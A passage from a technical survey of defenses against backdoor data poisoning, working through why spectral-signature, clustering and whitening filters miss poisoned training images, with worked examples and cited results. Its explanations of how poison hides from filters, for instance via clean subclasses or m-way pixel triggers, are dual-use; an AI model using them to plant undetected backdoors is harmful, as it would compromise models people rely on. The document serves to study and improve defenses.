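α(1 − α)D²

to the variance. This is the formula for poison with α in place of ε, so the covariance contains nothing that distinguishes the two.

Suppose a label has 10,000 images in three groups, each with variance 1 in every direction. The main group has 8,500 images. A clean subclass of 1,000 images lies at distance 10 from the main group, and 500 poisoned images lie at distance 12 from it in a perpendicular direction. The subclass adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9.0 to the variance along the line joining it to the main group, and the poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 144 = 6.84 along its corresponding line. The poison adds less variance, even though it is farther away, because it has half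 as many images.

The top eigenvalue is 10.2, and the top direction lies about 15 degrees from the line to the subclass. If the defender correctly assumes 500 poisons, the spectral signatures filter removes the 750 images with the highest outlier scores along that direction.

| Group | Images | Average outlier score | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 8,500 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Clean subclass | 1,000 | 80 | 750 |
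| Poison | 500 | 16 | 0 |

Every image removed under the quota is clean, so the backdoor survives. Doubling the quota to 1,500 would remove the entire subclass and about 390 of the poisoned images, leaving roughly 110.

Running the filter a second time works better. The 250 remaining images of the subclass add about 2.0 to the variance, while the poison now adds about 7.4, so the top direction turns towards the poison. The second pass removes all 500 poisoned images and 250 clean ones. This removes the backdoor, but the two passes together also delete at least three-quarters of the subclass. The bounded-covariance filter stops once the top eigenvalue is at most 9. The poison alone does not raise the eigenvalue above 9, so this filter would usually delete much of the subclass and then stop with nearly all the poison still in place.

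For poison at this distance and rate, a 10% subclass determines the top direction once it lies more than about 8.7 from the main group. Real subclasses may not be that far away. In the attack by Tran and colleagues with marked airplanes, the clean birds had a variance of at most about 285 in any direction. A subclass with 10% of the birds could therefore lie at most 56 units from the others, while the airplanes were 68 away. With only 250 airplanes at the same distance, the poison would add about 211 to the variance, and the variance along the birds' own top direction could be as large. This may partly explain why the filter missed 57 of 250 airplanes.

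### Two large groups and the "pets" experiment

Two subclasses of equal size cause a different problem. Suppose the clean images form two groups of 4,750 each, 10 units apart, and the 500 poisoned images lie 12 units from the midpoint in a perpendicular direction. The variance is about 24.8 along the line between the groups and 7.8 towards the poison, so the top direction runs from one clean group to the other. The poisoned images lie in the middle along this direction and get the lowest scores. The filter therefore removes 750 clean images, about 375 from each group, and none of the poisoned ones.

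Each clean group loses only about 8% of its images. A second pass helps little because the variance between the groups is still about 23. Repeated filtering quickly shrinks a small subclass, which then stops hiding the poison, but two large groups keep hiding it until the filter has removed much of the clean data.

The two cases also fit the theorems differently. If we ignore the noise within groups, two equal groups have a kurtosis of 1, below a Gaussian's 3, while a 90/10 split has a kurtosis of 8.1. Two equal groups therefore satisfy a tail bound proportional to the variance, and a defender who knew the variance between the groups could allow for it. The small distant subclass violates such a bound unless the bound's constant is large.

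In 2018, Tran and colleagues tested a class made of two equal groups by merging CIFAR-10's cats and dogs into one label, "pets". They added marked automobiles to this label, using four different marks, each at 5% and 10% poison. Before filtering, the network labelled between 89.8% and 99.7% of marked automobiles as pets. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs, and the retrained network labelled at most 0.3% of marked automobiles as pets. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed near 94%. They then did eight more runs in which they labelled marked pets as automobiles. The filter left at most 6 poisoned images, and the retrained network mislabelled at most 0.25% of marked pets. Only the first eight runs test the filter on a mixed class, because the automobile label contained no merged groups.

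The success is consistent with the calculation. In the example, two equal groups determine the top direction only if they are more than about 5.4 apart, a little under half the distance to the poison. Cats and dogs look alike, and the CIFAR-100 results suggest that a network places similar subclasses close together. Tran and colleagues write that the method depends on poison differing from clean images much more than clean images differ from one another. Merging cats with ships would be a harder test, and so would a label with one small, unusual subclass, though for a different reason.

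### Filters that expect one group per class

Some filters look for clusters directly. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed one that assumes a clean class forms one cluster and a poisoned class forms two.

1. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data and computes the feature vectors from its last hidden layer.
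2. For each label, the defender reduces the vectors to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently.
3. The defender splits them into two clusters with k-means.
4. The defender decides whether either cluster is poison.

Since step 3 always gives two clusters, step 4 is needed to tell whether either is poison. Chen and colleagues offer three rules for this. The first treats a cluster as poison if its share of the class is smaller than the largest share the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned. In their tests, clean classes split roughly in half, or 70/30 at worst.

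The second rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters are separated. If a point lies an average distance a from the other points in its cluster and b from those in the other cluster, its score is (b − a)/max(a, b). The defender averages this score over all points. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so the suggested threshold is between 0.10 and 0.15.

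Both tests can mistake a clean subclass for poisoned images. After independent component analysis, which normally rescales each of the ten dimensions to variance 1, a single Gaussian cloud split through the middle scores about 0.06. A clean class in which 10% of the images form a subclass at distance 10 scores about 0.2, which is in the range of the poisoned classes. Its smaller cluster is also about the size of a plausible attack.

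In the example with 85% main group, 10% subclass and 5% poison, k-means could separate the subclass, the poison or both together from the rest. These three splits account for nearly the same amount of variance, so which one it finds would depend largely on chance. If it separates only the subclass, the poison stays in the large cluster, which the defender keeps. At distance 10, k-means would cut the main group in half rather than isolate a group with less than about 1.8% of the images, whether clean or poisoned.

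Chen and colleagues recommend the third rule. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new network without it and uses that network to classify the removed images. If more of the images receive some other label than their own, the cluster counts as poison. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the ratio of images given their own label to images given the other label was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

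However, their clean clusters were large pieces of ordinary classes, so the new network still had similar images to learn from. If a cluster were a whole rare subclass, the network would have no similar images. In the data of Sohoni and colleagues, a standard network had 95.7% accuracy on the hair-colour task but only 40.3% on the worst subclass, even though it had trained on that subclass. If a cluster contained only faces from that subclass, the network would mislabel about 60% of them, for a ratio of about 0.7, and the rule would classify them as poison. Removing them from training would probably lower the ratio further.

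Chen and colleagues tested classes with several groups. They merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label and added poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s, and they also poisoned a label that contained many kinds of warning signs. The method separated poisoned from clean images with at least 99.9% accuracy in every test. They suggest that a network doesn't need to learn differences within a label, so the label's subclasses stay close together. The later results of Yang and colleagues weaken this explanation for ResNets and DenseNets. Even in the 2018 tests, the warning-sign label had a silhouette score of 0.09 with or without poison, so the score could not show whether the label was poisoned.

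Later evaluations were less favourable. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that many clean sets of images had higher silhouette scores than sets containing backdoor images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean features separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, as in the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. In one such attack, the spectral signatures filter removed all but 7 of 500 poisons, so at least some of the difficulty seems to come from the clustering.

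### Filtering each subclass separately

If subclasses cause the problem, the defender could divide each label into subclasses and filter each one separately. In the example, this works if the subclass labels are reliable and the poison is in the main group. The gap between the main group and the subclass then no longer adds variance, the top direction points toward the poison, and the filter removes all 500 poisoned images.

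But the attacker also chooses which subclass label the poison carries, so the defender has to guess how much poison each subclass contains. If the defender allows for 500 poisons in every subclass, the filter removes 750 of the small subclass's 1,000 images even when all of them are clean. Removing 7.5% of each subclass would discard fewer clean images, but if the attacker put all 500 poisons into the small subclass, the filter would remove only 112 of its 1,500 images and leave at least 388 poisons.

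Most datasets have no subclass labels, and if the defender finds subclasses by clustering, the poison may form a cluster of its own. The poisons are not outliers within that cluster, so a filter that removes 7.5% of it leaves about 460 of the 500 poisons. The defender still has to decide which whole clusters to keep.

Robust mixture learning aims to find the mean of every group when the data also contain outliers. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) explains that earlier methods require the fraction of outliers to be smaller than the smallest group, because otherwise the outliers can form false groups that look exactly like small real ones. For example, if 5% of the data may be poison and the smallest real group has 1%, the attacker can create up to five false groups of that size. The paper's method returns a list with more means than there are groups, so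 that the list includes every real mean, but it does not identify which means belong to false groups.

A defender who knows that every legitimate group is larger than the attack can delete any cluster small enough to be the attack. This would work in the example, where the subclass has 10% of the images and the poison 5%. But a defender who allowed for 7% poison would also delete the water-birds on land, the land-birds on water, the blond men and the eights in the table above, assuming clustering could isolate them.

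*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) evaluates clusters by how they affect training instead of by their size. It assumes that a backdoor makes the network learn behaviour it would not learn from clean data alone, so poisoned and clean data are incompatible. The method clusters the training data on this basis, then identifies the clean clusters with a boosting algorithm, which combines many weak classifiers. It needs no minimum group size, but a legitimate group that contradicts the usual pattern, such as water-birds on land, might also look incompatible with the rest.

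Losing such a group would barely change the usual measures of a filter. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) defines the false positive rate as the share of all clean examples that a defence removes. In the example with the 10% subclass, this rate is 7.9%, although the filter removed 75% of the subclass and none of the main group. For this reason, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends evaluating poison screening within benign subgroups.

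Average accuracy has the same weakness. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) removed the most suspicious 10% of a poisoned set of captioned images and retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images barely changed. But each class makes up only 0.1% of ImageNet's validation set, so a model that could no longer recognise one class would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

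## Variance concentrated in a few directions

A distant subclass makes a label's features vary far more in one direction than in the others. Trained networks produce the same imbalance in labels without distinct subclasses, and it can hide poisoned examples even if the clean features are exactly Gaussian.

The spectrum of one label's covariance consists of d eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, the variances along d perpendicular directions. The effective rank,

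r = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/λ₁,

is roughly the number of directions that carry the variance. If 512 features all have variance 1, r is 512. If one direction has variance 100 and the other 511 have variance 1, r is only 6.1.

The filters with the strongest guarantees assume the identity covariance, for which r equals d. If the clean variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, such a filter would have to cut off both tails in the first direction, deleting about 86% of the clean images, to reduce the variance there to 1. The defender could avoid this by dividing all the data by 10, so that no variance exceeds 1. But the clean variance in the other direction would then be 0.01, and the filter would detect poison there only if it raised the variance above 1.

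### Spectra of trained networks

Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo made an early measurement in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, computed the rank of the matrix of feature vectors at three layers, and counted how many directions held 99.5% of the variance.

| Layer | Features | Rank | Directions with 99.5% of the variance |
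|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the output | 512 | 85 | 29 |
| Further in | 256 | 255 | 239 |
| Deepest of the three | 512 | 478 | 463 |

The layer closest to the output has an effective rank of at most about 29, because the largest of 29 variances is at least their average. In the other two layers, variance is spread across nearly all directions, so the spectrum may be much flatter for a filter applied to an earlier layer.

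The paper does not state whether these ranks describe one class or all ten together. If they describe all ten, differences between class means account for part of the variance, and a single class could have a higher effective rank. The singular values that Tran and colleagues list for single classes give a partial check. For their clean bird images, the second and third eigenvalues were about 87% and 66% of the first, so several directions had similar variances.

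Classes differ in the shape of their spectra as well as in the overall scale that Müller and Hein compared. Ndiour and colleagues trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, giving its last hidden layer three features so that they could plot them. Only one class was spread mainly along a single axis.

### A cluster in a low-variance direction

Suppose a label has 5,000 images, of which 250 (5%) are poison. The clean images have variance 100 along one direction and 1 along another. The poison has the same spread, but its centre lies 5 units away in the low-variance direction. It adds

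0.05 × 0.95 × 25 ≈ 1.19

to the variance there, which rises from 1 to 2.19. The top eigenvalue is still 100, so the top direction does not move and the filter is as blind as it was with the vertically stretched clouds of birds and airplanes. When the spectral signatures filter removes 375 images, only about 19 of them are poison.

The direction of greatest variance would turn towards the poison only if the poison lay more than 45.6 units away. At 5 units, the poison moves the mean by only 0.25, well within the error of order 2.2 that is possible under bounded covariance with σ = 10.

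Hayase and colleagues show a real case with m-way pixel attacks, in which the attacker splits the poisoned images into m groups, marks each group with a different pixel, and uses all m pixels at once on test images. This spreads the poison over several directions and adds less variance to each. With two groups and 250 poisoned images in total, the poisoned images were indistinguishable from the clean ones along the top two directions. The features varied less along the two directions that best separated poisoned from clean images. The spectral signatures filter therefore failed under most of the attacks they tested.

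### Whitening

Whitening rescales the data so that the clean variance becomes 1 in every direction. If the clean mean is μ and the clean covariance is C, each feature vector h becomes

C^(−1/2)(h − μ).

In coordinates along the eigenvectors of C, this divides each coordinate by its standard deviation √λᵢ.

In the example, whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The poison still lies 5 units away, but its direction now has variance 2.19 and every other direction has variance 1, so the top direction points at the poison. The filter removes 375 images, of which about 248 are poison, and leaves about 2 poisoned images in the data.

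Whitening can also help with subclasses. In the earlier example with 8,500 ordinary images, a clean subclass of 1,000 and 500 poisoned images, the filter removed 750 subclass images and no poisoned ones. If the defender first whitened the data by the true clean covariance, the gap between the subclass and the other clean images would count as ordinary variation. One pass would then remove all 500 poisoned images and 250 clean ones, about 26 of them from the subclass. This requires an estimate of C that includes the subclass. If the estimation method excluded the subclass as outliers, whitening would leave it as far from the other images as before.

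Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, give what they describe as the first theoretical justification of filters that whiten with a robust covariance. In federated learning, a server trains a shared model on data that stay with many separate clients, and their filter inspects one average feature vector per client. They assume that the clean and poisoned vectors are both Gaussian and that the poison varies less than the clean data in every direction. The theorem depends on the whitened distance between the two means,

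ρ = |C^(−1/2)Δ|,

where Δ is the difference between the means. If ρ is at least a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ < 1 bounds the poison's variance relative to the clean variance, the filter reduces the poisoned fraction from ε to order ε^m. Any power m is possible, but a larger m needs a larger constant.

The logarithm comes from the error in the covariance estimate. The poison adds about ερ² to the whitened variance along its own direction, while robust estimation of a Gaussian covariance has a relative error of order ε·log(1/ε), so the poison stands out if ρ² is several times log(1/ε).

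This requirement is much weaker than that of the separation lemma, which requires a distance of √(6/ε) standard deviations along the top direction. That distance is 11 at ε = 5% and 77 at ε = 0.1%, whereas √log(1/ε) is 1.7 and 2.6, before the unspecified constant.

In exchange, the theorem requires Gaussian data and on the order of d²/ε³ samples. With 32 features and ε = 15%, that is about 300,000 clients, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The server drew 50 clients per round in the experiments, so the theorem does not explain the results there.

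### Whitening by the contaminated covariance

A defender does not know C. The obvious substitute is the covariance of all 5,000 images, including the poisoned ones, which has variances of 100 and 2.19 in the example. Rescaling the data by this covariance makes both variances 1. The same happens with any data set and any number of features, so no direction has more variance than another, and the top direction a computer returns is arbitrary.

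Wang and colleagues use this to show that neither step is enough without the other. In their construction, the clean data have mean 0 and covariance

σ²(I − (1 − δ)uuᵀ),

so the variance is σ² in every direction except u, where it is only δσ². All the poison sits at a single point, a distance a along u.

- Without whitening, a large enough σ² makes the top direction perpendicular to u. All the poison then lies at the centre of the clean data along the top direction. The filter removes only clean points, and the poisoned fraction rises. At ε = 5%, removing 7.5% of the points raises it to 5.4%.
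- With whitening by the contaminated covariance, the top direction is as good as random. In 512 dimensions, its inner product with u is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04, and the poison again lies near the centre.

Two of the paper's printed bounds do not match its construction. The paper requires δ ≤ a/(c² log(1/ε)), where c is the theorem's constant, but the condition on ρ gives δ ≤ a²/(σ²c² log(1/ε)). Without σ² in the bound, a large enough σ² would violate the separation the example needs. The paper also bounds the inner product with a random direction by 2/d, but that bound applies to the square of the inner product. The argument still holds with both corrections.

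Scoring each point by its whitened length does not solve the problem of a contaminated covariance either, because the poison inflates the variance that the defender divides by. After whitening, the mean of a fraction ε of the data is at most √((1 − ε)/ε) from the overall mean, however far away the poison was originally. At ε = 5%, this distance is 4.4, which adds at most 19 to the squared length. With 512 features, the squared lengths of clean Gaussian vectors have a standard deviation of about 32.

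The covariance estimate can tolerate some poison. If robust estimation removes four-fifths of the poison before computing the covariance, the estimated variance along the low-variance direction is about 1.25, and the whitened variance of the full data is 2.19/1.25, or 1.75. If it removes half, the whitened variance is about 1.36. Both values exceed the top eigenvalue of about 1.13 that sampling noise alone would produce with 20 features and 5,000 images, so the poison would still determine the top direction.

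### Whitening in pretrained networks

Müller and Hein examined the Mahalanobis distance, a score for detecting unfamiliar images. It is the length of a feature vector after whitening, so studies of it show how whitening behaves on real features when no poisoned data distorts the covariance.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested it on 22 image networks. Like Müller and Hein, they used one covariance for all classes and set the threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet images. The share of unfamiliar images that the method wrongly accepted, averaged over five sets, ranged from 25% for a large vision transformer to 57% for a version of EVA02, another vision transformer.

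Recomputing the score with only the highest-variance directions, and then with only the lowest-variance ones, showed which directions mattered. Some networks came close to their best result with a few of the highest-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes, the best result came mostly from the low-variance directions.

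They also tested a relative score, which subtracts the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all images. The two distances cancel along any direction where the class means coincide and the variance within classes equals the overall variance, so the subtraction discounts directions that carry no information about the class. The table shows the average share of unfamiliar images accepted under each score.

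| Network | Whitened distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| EVA02, ImageNet-21k | 57% | 37% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-21k | 53% | 40% |
| DINOv2 | 34% | 41% |
| Large vision transformer, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 25% | 27% |

For the two networks at the top, the whitened distance apparently heavily weighted unhelpful directions. For DINOv2, subtracting the second distance removed useful information. Low-variance directions can therefore hold signal or noise, depending on the network.

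Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the training features that predict these differences, and settled on the product of two numbers. One is the slope s of the within-class spectrum, obtained by fitting a straight line to log λᵢ against i. The other is the local intrinsic dimension m, which they estimate from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r₅₀ from a point to its 50 nearest neighbours:

m = −1 / [ (1/50) Σⱼ log(rⱼ/r₅₀) ].

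If data fill an m-dimensional sheet, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by 2^m. The formula recovers m from this growth, and the estimates are averaged over all points.

Networks with a lower m·|s| missed fewer unfamiliar images. The rank correlations for three versions of the score were between 0.72 and 0.85. If log λᵢ fell exactly linearly with i, m·|s| would be the drop in log variance over m successive directions. The variance would fall by 18% when m·|s| is 0.2 and by 86% when it is 2. On this reading, whitening works better when the clean variance changes little across as many directions as the data vary in locally.

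The correlation comes from a few dozen networks at most, and it was found for unfamiliar images, so it may not apply to poisoned ones. Poisoned images contain a trigger that the network learned during training, so their features may shift in directions that the features of unfamiliar images never do. The study also averages the covariance over classes, so its spectra do not show how much classes differ.

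### Low rank and the amount of data

A low effective rank reduces the data needed to estimate a mean. The average of n clean vectors typically differs from the true mean by √(total variance/n), and the total variance is r·λ₁, the effective rank times the top eigenvalue. If the variances start at 100 and each is 83.3% of the one before, then 29 directions hold 99.5% of the variance, as in the ResNet-18, and the effective rank is 6. With 5,000 images, the error is about 0.35. If all 512 directions had variance 100, the error would be 3.2, and matching 0.35 would take about 430,000 images. Poison adds an error of up to order √(ελ₁) under bounded covariance, which depends on the top eigenvalue and not on the number of features.

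A low effective rank helps whitening much less, because whitening divides by the variance in every direction, so the error in each variance must be small relative to that variance. In the model spectrum, the 60th direction has a variance of about 0.002, 48,000 times smaller than the top eigenvalue. An error of 0.002 would not matter for the mean but could double that variance or reduce it to zero. If some variances are exactly zero, as for 427 of the 512 features in the ResNet-18's last layer, C has no inverse and whitening is undefined.

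For Gaussian data, the relative error depends only on the number of features k and the number of images n. The same sampling noise that inflates the top eigenvalue of whitened clean data to about (1 + √(k/n))² also shrinks the smallest one to about (1 − √(k/n))². With 5,000 images:

| Features | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 60 | 0.79 | 1.23 |
| 512 | 0.46 | 1.74 |
| 4,096 | 0.009 | 3.63 |

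With 4,096 features, whitening would multiply the variance of new clean images along the worst direction by about 110.

A robust estimate makes this more dangerous because it leaves some images out. Suppose it sets aside 250 of 5,000 images, all of them clean, and computes the covariance from the remaining 4,750. After whitening with 4,096 features, the squared lengths of the 250 would average about 7.3 times those of the others, even though the two groups do not otherwise differ. A filter that scored by length would then remove the 250, which would make the decision to set them aside appear correct. With 60 features, the factor is only 1.01.

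Rare feature values can mislead the filter even if k is small. Suppose a feature is close to zero for nearly every image, with a standard deviation of 0.001, but equals 0.05 for ten clean ones. A robust estimate of the standard deviation excludes those ten as outliers and remains 0.001. After whitening, they lie 50 standard deviations out and add about 5 to the variance along that feature, four times what the 250 poisoned images added in the earlier example. The top direction would then point toward ten clean images. Before whitening, the feature was far too small to influence the filter.

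### How many directions to keep

SPECTRE, a filter by Hayase and colleagues, works on the features of one label. It projects them onto the k leading directions before whitening, which avoids the directions with the least variance.

1. Centre the feature vectors and project them onto the k directions of largest variance, computed from all the data, poison included.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data robustly within those k dimensions.
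3. Whiten all the projected vectors with these estimates.
4. Score each vector with a weighted sum of its squared coordinates, in which directions with more variance than 1 count for more.
5. Remove the 1.5εn vectors with the highest scores.

Step 4 weights the top direction of the whitened data e⁴ (about 55) times as heavily as a direction with variance 1. The resulting score is a compromise between the whitened length, which weights all directions equally, and the squared position along the top direction alone. It suits m-way attacks, whose poison stands out in several directions.

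Step 1 discards any poison outside the k leading directions, and whitening cannot recover it. In the model spectrum with an effective rank of 6, suppose 5% of the data is poison lying along the 26th direction, where the clean variance is about 1.

| Distance of the poison | Variance along its direction | Rank of that direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 22nd |
| 10 | 5.8 | 17th |
| 15 | 11.7 | 13th |
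| 25 | 30.7 | 8th |
| 46 | 102 | 1st |

With k = 20, SPECTRE would miss the poison at distance 5, although the poison lies almost five clean standard deviations away. With k = 22, it would keep the poison's direction and could detect it. The spectral signatures filter corresponds to keeping only one direction, so the poison must be at a distance of 46 for the filter to detect it.

Hayase and colleagues explain that when k is too large, the additional directions may contain heavy-tailed clean data, which distort the covariance estimate if the sample is small. They show that k = 60 can fail completely, even though the table for Gaussian data gives errors of only about 20% at that k. This suggests that the low-variance directions do have heavy tails. The paper's guarantee for the covariance estimate requires at least on the order of k²/ε² samples. At ε = 5%, ignoring constants and logarithms,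 5,000 images would be enough for only three directions.

They therefore propose an algorithm that chooses k for each data set, and report that it performs nearly as well as the best k found by trying every value. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, describe the projection mainly as a way to save computation and consider it less critical than whitening. Their baseline versions of SPECTRE always use 32 directions. Their filter inspects averages over a client's images, and averaging makes heavy tails lighter, so extra directions may harm it less than they would a filter that inspects individual images.

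A simpler rule is to keep enough directions to explain a fixed share of the variance. Ndiour and colleagues applied this rule to detecting unfamiliar images and chose the share using a separate set of images from outside the training classes, but a defender against poisoning usually has no examples of the attack to tune on. In the model spectrum, the leading 12 directions hold 89% of the variance and the leading 29 hold 99.5%, so a threshold of 89% would discard the poison in every row of the table except those at distances 25 and 46.

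The discarded directions can also be informative. Ndiour and colleagues scored images by their reconstruction error, the length of the part of the feature vector that the projection removes. They compared it with a Gaussian score computed within the kept directions, measuring how often each score rated a random house-number photograph from SVHN as more suspicious than a random CIFAR-10 test image. At the ResNet-18 layer closest to the output, where 29 directions hold nearly all the variance, the reconstruction error did so 96.7% of the time and the Gaussian score 95.0%. At the next layer in, the reconstruction error did so only 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and the Gaussian score 88.8%.

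## Robust mean estimators run on real embeddings

The calculations so far predict trouble for filters that assume equal variance in every direction, and measurements suggest that real features have very unequal variances. Anderson and Phillips tested about a dozen estimators on feature vectors from real networks and on synthetic data of known shape. In the main tests, they contaminated the data and measured each estimate's distance from the mean of the clean data.

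### The estimators

The baseline is the plain mean of all points, contamination included. Below, τ is the contamination rate that the user assumes, which in most experiments equalled the true rate. The main competitors were:

- The eigenvalue filter is the iterative filter for sub-Gaussian data, with the alarm level corrected for small samples.
- Entropy scoring uses the same loop and the same alarm, but it scores points along all directions of high variance. Each round deletes the highest-scoring points, a fraction τ/2 of the data.
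- Projected gradient descent gives each point a weight and adjusts the weights to make the top eigenvalue of the weighted covariance as small as possible. It caps each weight so that the estimate cannot rest on a few points.
- LRV, named after Lai, Rao and Vempala, splits the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. It averages the low-variance half, with less weight on distant points, and repeats the process on the other half. When one or two directions remain, it takes the median.
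- The simplified Lee–Valiant estimator makes a rough estimate from half the points, discards the fraction τ of points farthest from it, and averages the remaining points of the other half.
- Median of means splits the data into ten groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the ten averages, feature by feature.

Entropy scoring comes from Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. A filter that scores points along the top direction alone misses outliers that lie in other directions. If the attacker spreads outliers over d perpendicular directions, such a filter may need d rounds. The entropy score of a feature vector hᵢ is

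sᵢ = (hᵢ − μ)ᵀ U (hᵢ − μ), with U = exp(αC) / tr exp(αC),

where μ and C are the mean and covariance of all the data and α is a number the user picks. The matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors of C and turns each eigenvalue λ into e^(αλ). The score is therefore a weighted sum of squared positions along the eigenvectors, and the weights add up to 1. At α = 0 every direction has the same weight, and the score is the squared length of the centred vector divided by d. As α grows, the weight moves to the top direction, and the score becomes that of the spectral signatures filter. SPECTRE uses a score of this kind after whitening.

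The vertically stretched clouds of birds and airplanes show the effect of α. The variance was 9 vertically and 3.1 horizontally, and the airplanes stood out only horizontally. With α = 0.1, the airplanes have an average score of about 14 and the birds about 6. With α = 4, the vertical direction has about 18 billion times the weight of the horizontal one, and the scores again fail to separate the airplanes from the birds. Anderson and Phillips use α = 4, as in the original code, and report that varying α from 0.5 to 200 made little difference in simple experiments.

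Dong and colleagues found that their score does especially well when the clean variance is nearly equal in all directions, or when whitening can make it so. Anderson and Phillips did not whiten their data. When the covariance was unknown, they divided the data by the square root of the average variance, estimated from the contaminated sample. This makes the average variance 1 but leaves the relative differences between directions unchanged.

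### Sentences, cats and words

For the first test on real features, Anderson and Phillips asked ChatGPT-4o for 400 sentences that use "field" to mean farmland and 400 that use it to mean an area of study. They took the feature vector of the word "field" in each sentence from four small language models: MiniLM (384 features), T5 (512), BERT and ALBERT (768 each). The farmland sentences were the clean data, and the study sentences were the contamination, which made up 0 to 45% of 400 points.

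The farmland data are less varied than the design intended because ChatGPT repeated some sentences. "The field was a vibrant green after the rain" appears at least six times. Identical sentences give identical feature vectors, so the clean data contain fewer than 400 distinct points and some tight clumps.

The image test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with cats as clean data and dogs as contamination. Four pretrained networks produced the embeddings, which had between 512 features (ResNet-18) and 2,048 (ResNet-50). The smallest test used GloVe, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context. Pleasant words were the clean data and unpleasant words were the contamination. Each sample had 100 words, and the vectors had 50 to 300 features.

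Anderson and Phillips also ran each estimator on clean data. The true mean of real data is unknown, so they left out one point at a time, estimated the mean from the others, and measured the distance from the estimate to the left-out point. They averaged the smallest 90% of these distances.

This measure is not very sensitive to estimation error, because most of the distance comes from the spread of the points themselves. For 400 Gaussian points with 768 features of variance 1, a typical point lies about 27.7 from the true mean. An estimator that used only five of the points would be off by about 12, nine times the plain mean's error, but its average distance would rise by only about 10%. An estimator that does visibly worse on this measure has therefore made a large error.

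### Results on real features

| Features | Data | Eigenvalue filter | Entropy scoring with an early stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Field", four language models | clean | worse than the plain mean | about equal to the plain mean |
| | contaminated | far worse than the plain mean | almost equal to the mean of the clean points |
| Cats, four image networks | clean | mostly worse than the plain mean | about equal to the plain mean |
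| | contaminated with dogs | far worse than the plain mean | almost equal to the mean of the clean points |
| Pleasant words, GloVe | clean | about equal to the plain mean | about equal to the plain mean |
| | contaminated | equal to the plain mean | better than the plain mean at 200 and 300 features, but well short of the clean mean |

No estimator clearly beat the plain mean on clean data. With contamination, the estimators' rankings on language-model and image embeddings reversed those from the synthetic tests. Projected gradient descent and LRV, which were among the best on synthetic Gaussian data, were mostly no better than the plain mean on images, and LRV was often worse at low contamination. The Lee–Valiant estimator did about as well as entropy scoring on three of the four language models, but not on images. When Anderson and Phillips swapped the two meanings of "field", the results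 stayed much the same, except that Lee–Valiant broke down on MiniLM.

On GloVe, the eigenvalue filter returned the plain mean. Its alarm must have gone off at least some of the time, because entropy scoring uses the same alarm and did change the estimate. The filter then either found no cut-off or marked every point as an outlier, and in both cases the code returns the plain mean.

Median of means also did well on the language models and images, but this probably reflects how the data were arranged. If the ten groups are random, each contains about the same share of contamination as the whole sample, so all ten averages and their median shift together. With 5,000 images, the estimate should then be nearly as far off as the plain mean, but Anderson and Phillips report that it almost reached the clean mean at 10% contamination. That would happen if the contaminated points were stored together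 and the groups were consecutive blocks, because all the dog images would fall into one group. The eigenvalue and entropy scores do not depend on the order of the data, so this would not affect the comparison between them.

### The early stop

Entropy scoring worked on real features only with an extra rule. The filter stops once it has deleted more than 2τ of the points and returns the mean of the rest, even if the alarm is still on. Without this rule, entropy scoring did much worse than the plain mean on MiniLM and BERT, on both clean and contaminated data, and its results varied far more between runs.

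The stopping rule from the theory did not work on these features, because the top eigenvalue stayed above the alarm level even after the filter had deleted twice as many points as were contaminated. With the early stop, the user's guess τ determines how much the filter deletes. At τ = 10%, each round deletes 5%, so the filter stops after the fifth round, having deleted about a quarter of the data. The spectral signatures filter would remove 15% at the same τ.

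In a synthetic test with 20% contamination, setting τ too low hurt the version with the early stop, but setting it too high did not. On synthetic Gaussian data the early stop almost never took effect, because only real contamination triggered the alarm. The early stop did little for the eigenvalue filter, which still failed on the real features.

### Synthetic data of known shape

The synthetic runs rule out some departures from a Gaussian as causes of this failure. By default, Anderson and Phillips used 500 points with 500 features and 10% contamination. On Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, the plain mean was off by 2.47, the eigenvalue filter by 1.07 and entropy scoring by 1.04. The mean of the 450 clean points alone would be off by about 1.05.

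The second column below gives the largest clean variance divided by the average variance, calculated from the definitions of the distributions for 500 features. The alarm responds to this ratio once the data have average variance 1.

| Clean data | Largest ÷ average variance | Eigenvalue filter | Entropy scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal variances | 1 | matches the clean mean | matches the clean mean |
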